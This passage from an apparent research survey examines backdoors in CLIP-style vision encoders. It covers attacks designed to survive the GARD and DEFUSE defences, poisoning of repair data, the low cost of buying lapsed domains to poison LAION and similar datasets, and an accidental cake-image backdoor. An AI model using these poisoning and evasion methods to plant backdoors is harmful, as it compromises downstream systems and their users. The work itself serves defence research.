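Wang and colleagues tested two strategies that an attacker could use against GARD. In one, the attacker simulates the repair while planting the backdoor and trains the backdoor to survive it. In the other, the attacker tries to hide the sensitivity that GARD searches for. They applied each strategy to BadCLIP and BadVision, which gave four backdoored models. Attack success rates on these models were at least 97.01% before repair and at most 0.76% afterwards.

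The first strategy was a fairly weak test because the attack prepared for only the start of the repair. It simulated two training updates, whereas the full repair, with ten passes through 20,000 pictures in batches of 64, takes about 3,100. The result is good evidence that the repair withstands a simple adaptive attacker, but weaker evidence that it withstands one with more computing power.

DEFUSE performed worse when Chen and colleagues altered trigger images to raise their scores. The area under the ROC curve (the probability that a random trigger image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one) fell to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before the test brought it back up to 0.90. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense* reports no attack designed against CLIPGuard, so the low attack success rates it reports apply only to attackers who did not expect the defense.

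Stronger original training can also make a backdoor harder to remove. In the tests of a physical patch in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense*, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% increased the attack's success only slightly without a defence, from 90.67% to 99.80%, but roughly doubled it after CleanCLIP, from 31.34% to 62.30%. Hossain and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the same effect, since more of the backdoor survived in OpenAI's CLIP than in the smaller model, even with a larger repair set. But the two models also acquired their backdoors differently, so the size of the original training set may not be the reason. *BadCLIP++* reports that its attack, which was built for persistence, resists a wide range of existing defences. The GARD tests cover six attacks but not this one.

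Repair can fail even without a clever attacker if the supposedly clean data contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues added BadCLIP trigger images with the target's label to GARD's 20,000 images. One raised attack success after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, two to 68.68%, and twenty to 98.80%. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the failure. By contrast, up to 30,000 poisoned images in the training data for DEFUSE's generator, about 3.3% of the total, had little effect on DEFUSE. The generator never updates the suspect encoder, so those images can't strengthen the backdoor. Retraining the encoder itself requires checking the repair data almost image by image.

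## Evidence from real datasets and released models

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the backdoors on purpose. There is also good evidence that an outsider could have altered enough of several public datasets to plant one. In one documented case, a released encoder seems to have learned a backdoor by accident. No confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in a released vision encoder appears to be public as of October 2026.

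### How much of a dataset an outsider could alter

Many large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Each developer who uses a list downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. By then, the picture at an address or the owner of the website may have changed.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an outsider could have taken over. Seven pair pictures with captions, and the other three are older collections of faces. They counted the pictures hosted on expired domains that were for sale. The table shows five of the image-text datasets. The last column gives the share of these pictures multiplied by the size of the dataset.

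| Dataset | Released | Pictures | Share on lapsed sites | Share for sale for $1,000 | Pictures for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
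| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |

These shares are approximate. The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% across all ten datasets, while its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and about 0.1% of its pictures were for sale within the $1,000 budget on the day it was released.

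At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 pictures, for about $60 a year. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked about half the time at that poisoning rate. Even if success depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples, an attacker would need about 40,000 examples at this scale, so the attack would still have been affordable.

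The captions are a bigger obstacle. Carlini and Terzis assumed an attacker who controls both the picture and the caption in each poisoned pair, but someone who takes over a website controls only the picture. If one caption in a thousand mentions the target, 41,000 pictures provide only about 41 useful pairs.

To test whether an attacker could use existing captions, Carlini and colleagues replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. They chose ten ImageNet classes that already appeared in several captions of purchasable pictures. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model assigned the chosen photograph to the intended class 60% of the time. A second attack made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

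This dataset is over 100 times larger than the one in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiments, so the result is evidence that poisoning still works at a realistic scale. But the attack shifted the embeddings of particular photographs, without using a trigger. Shifting the embedding of every image that contains a trigger may require more poisoned examples.

This result also leaves it unclear how the required number of poisoned pairs grows with the dataset. Carlini and Terzis's attack with three pairs in 3 million, a poisoning rate of 0.0001%, succeeded 40% of the time. The rate in the larger experiment was two and a half times as high if each target had 1,000 pictures to itself, but only a quarter as high if the ten classes shared the 1,000. The second case would suggest that a smaller share is enough in a larger dataset.

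The cost estimate applies only to people who download a public list after someone has taken over the websites. Carlini and colleagues tested whether people were still downloading the datasets by registering six lapsed sites for each one and logging the requests, returning only an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, using strict criteria to exclude ordinary web crawlers. OpenAI never published the list behind CLIP's original training data, so these figures don't show how exposed that model was.

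### Looking for signs of tampering

Carlini and colleagues also looked for websites that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files, they found one such site among those with more than ten pictures. A company that buys up web addresses owned it and returned an advertisement in place of every picture. An exact comparison of files found two more candidates, but these still had their original owners, who had briefly let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the pictures.

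For LAION-400M, they had only CLIP embeddings of the original pictures, so they counted a picture as changed if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. By August 2022, 183 million pictures had changed, about 45% of the dataset. They examined a few thousand of the affected websites, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

This is reassuring about one kind of attack on two datasets, but a few hundred poisoned pictures would be easy to miss among 183 million changed ones, particularly if they were spread over many small sites. The method also can't find pictures that already contained a trigger when the dataset was compiled, because those pictures haven't changed.

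### What the dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a different code. A developer can therefore discard any picture that has changed since the maintainers collected it. Six datasets now include hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

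The hashes protect only developers who switch on the check, and the check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often only through resizing or compression, so a developer who insisted on exact matches would lose about 62% of the pictures still online. A more tolerant comparison would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker could design a picture to pass it.

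MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Even when a dataset has hashes, a match shows only that an image hasn't changed, not that the original collection was safe to train on.

### The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions

The original Conceptual Captions data seem to contain an unintentional backdoor. Huang and colleagues found it when they ran their density-based detector on the dataset without adding any poison. Pictures of a birthday cake with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon" appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the data. That is more than twice the number of poisoned pairs in Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor experiment on the same dataset. Checking file hashes would not flag these pairs, because they are part of the original data.

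Huang and colleagues then searched for a trigger that would reproduce the effect and added it to ImageNet photographs. Their own model chose the cake caption for 92.38% of the photographs. They also tested a ResNet-50 released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes CLIP models, and the trigger succeeded 98.92% of the time. According to their project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, the OpenCLIP figure was 98.8%, and the test covered all of ImageNet's validation photographs, with the cake caption added to the usual 1,000 class descriptions. Random guessing among these 1,001 options would choose the cake caption about 0.1% of the time.

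Guessing is a weak baseline here because the search for the trigger started from a picture of a cake. If the finished trigger still looks like a cake, even an encoder that wasn't trained on the 798 pairs might match it with a caption about cakes. Huang and colleagues report much lower success rates for two control triggers, 45.37% and 13.09%, but those searches started from random values, so the different starting points could explain part of the gap.

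The link between the dataset and the OpenCLIP model is also indirect. Huang and colleagues counted the cakes in Conceptual Captions, but the OpenCLIP model was trained on Conceptual 12M. The larger dataset may well contain the same or similar cakes, since both were collected from captioned pictures on the web, but the count from Conceptual Captions doesn't establish that. A stronger test would be to remove the cake pictures, retrain the same network and try the same trigger on the same photographs. If the trigger worked much less often, the repeated pairs would be the cause.

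Even with these doubts, the finding fits the earlier mathematical argument about repeated pairs. The mechanism needs repetition and a stable visual cue, so a stock picture that hundreds of web pages copy can create the link as well as an attacker's patch can.

Unlike in a deliberate patch attack, the subject of the cake pictures recurs. Removing near-duplicates before training would probably eliminate much of this accidental backdoor, but it would do little against a small mark on hundreds of otherwise different photographs.

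The same trigger worked on two separately trained models from different groups. This adds to the concern that a trusted encoder may have the same backdoor as a suspect one.

### How far one encoder can spread

*Safety in Embodied AI* describes CLIP and SigLIP as shared backbones for visual perception, whose weaknesses spread to the systems built on them. LLaVA-1.5 and Stable Diffusion contain a CLIP encoder, and search systems can also use one.

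Training data is also reused. The LAION-400M team used CLIP to filter image-text pairs, so one company's encoder helped select the data for later encoders. Carlini and colleagues note that LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset draw almost all their images from LAION-2B-en. A problem in LAION-2B-en can therefore reach developers who never download it directly.

These examples show that well-known systems often reuse encoders, but not what share of deployed products depends on any one encoder. Download counts are a poor measure of that share, because one download can supply a product with millions of users, while thousands of others can come from automated tests. Many companies also don't disclose which encoder their products contain.

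Exposure also depends on how a product uses the encoder. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), an audit of CLIP backdoors, notes that researchers usually test a backdoor through the output it was designed to affect, while a deployed system may use a different output. A backdoor in the image embeddings can affect a classifier built on those embeddings, but a backdoor that relies on a prompt-learning mechanism may do nothing in a system without that mechanism. A failed attack on one product is therefore weak evidence that another product using the same encoder is safe.

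### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety

Carlini and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had carried out a real attack by poisoning a web-scale dataset. The publicly known backdoored encoders come from researchers, who label them as backdoored and release them so others can test detectors.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would have been to notice a malicious backdoor. Let p be the probability that an encoder has a backdoor before anyone checks it, and d the probability that someone would have found the backdoor if it existed. If clean encoders never cause false alarms, the probability that an encoder has a backdoor when nobody has reported one is

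P(backdoor | no report) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Nobody knows the real value of p, but suppose it is 5%. If people tested every encoder with a method that catches 99% of backdoors, the lack of a report would reduce the probability to about 0.05%. If the test caught 90% of backdoors but people ran it on only one encoder in ten, d would be 9%, and the probability would fall only to about 4.6%.

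*The Platonic Defense* notes that existing defences often require labels, knowledge of the attack or access to the training data, and that people who download an encoder usually have none of these. Some defences work only for certain kinds of trigger or only for image-text models. Even DECREE, which needs no labels or original training data, missed two known attacks.

Ordinary use is also unlikely to expose a backdoor, because a single wrong label looks like any other mistake. Researchers found the cake trigger only after searching the training data of a public dataset with a new detector.

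Finding a suspicious trigger would not prove intent, since an ordinary adversarial weakness or an accident like the cakes could also explain it. To confirm an attack, investigators would need evidence from outside the embeddings, such as the altered training examples and a record of who added them, or a trusted earlier copy of the weights. Suppliers often release only the finished encoder, so investigators might find a malicious backdoor but be unable to confirm that someone planted it deliberately.
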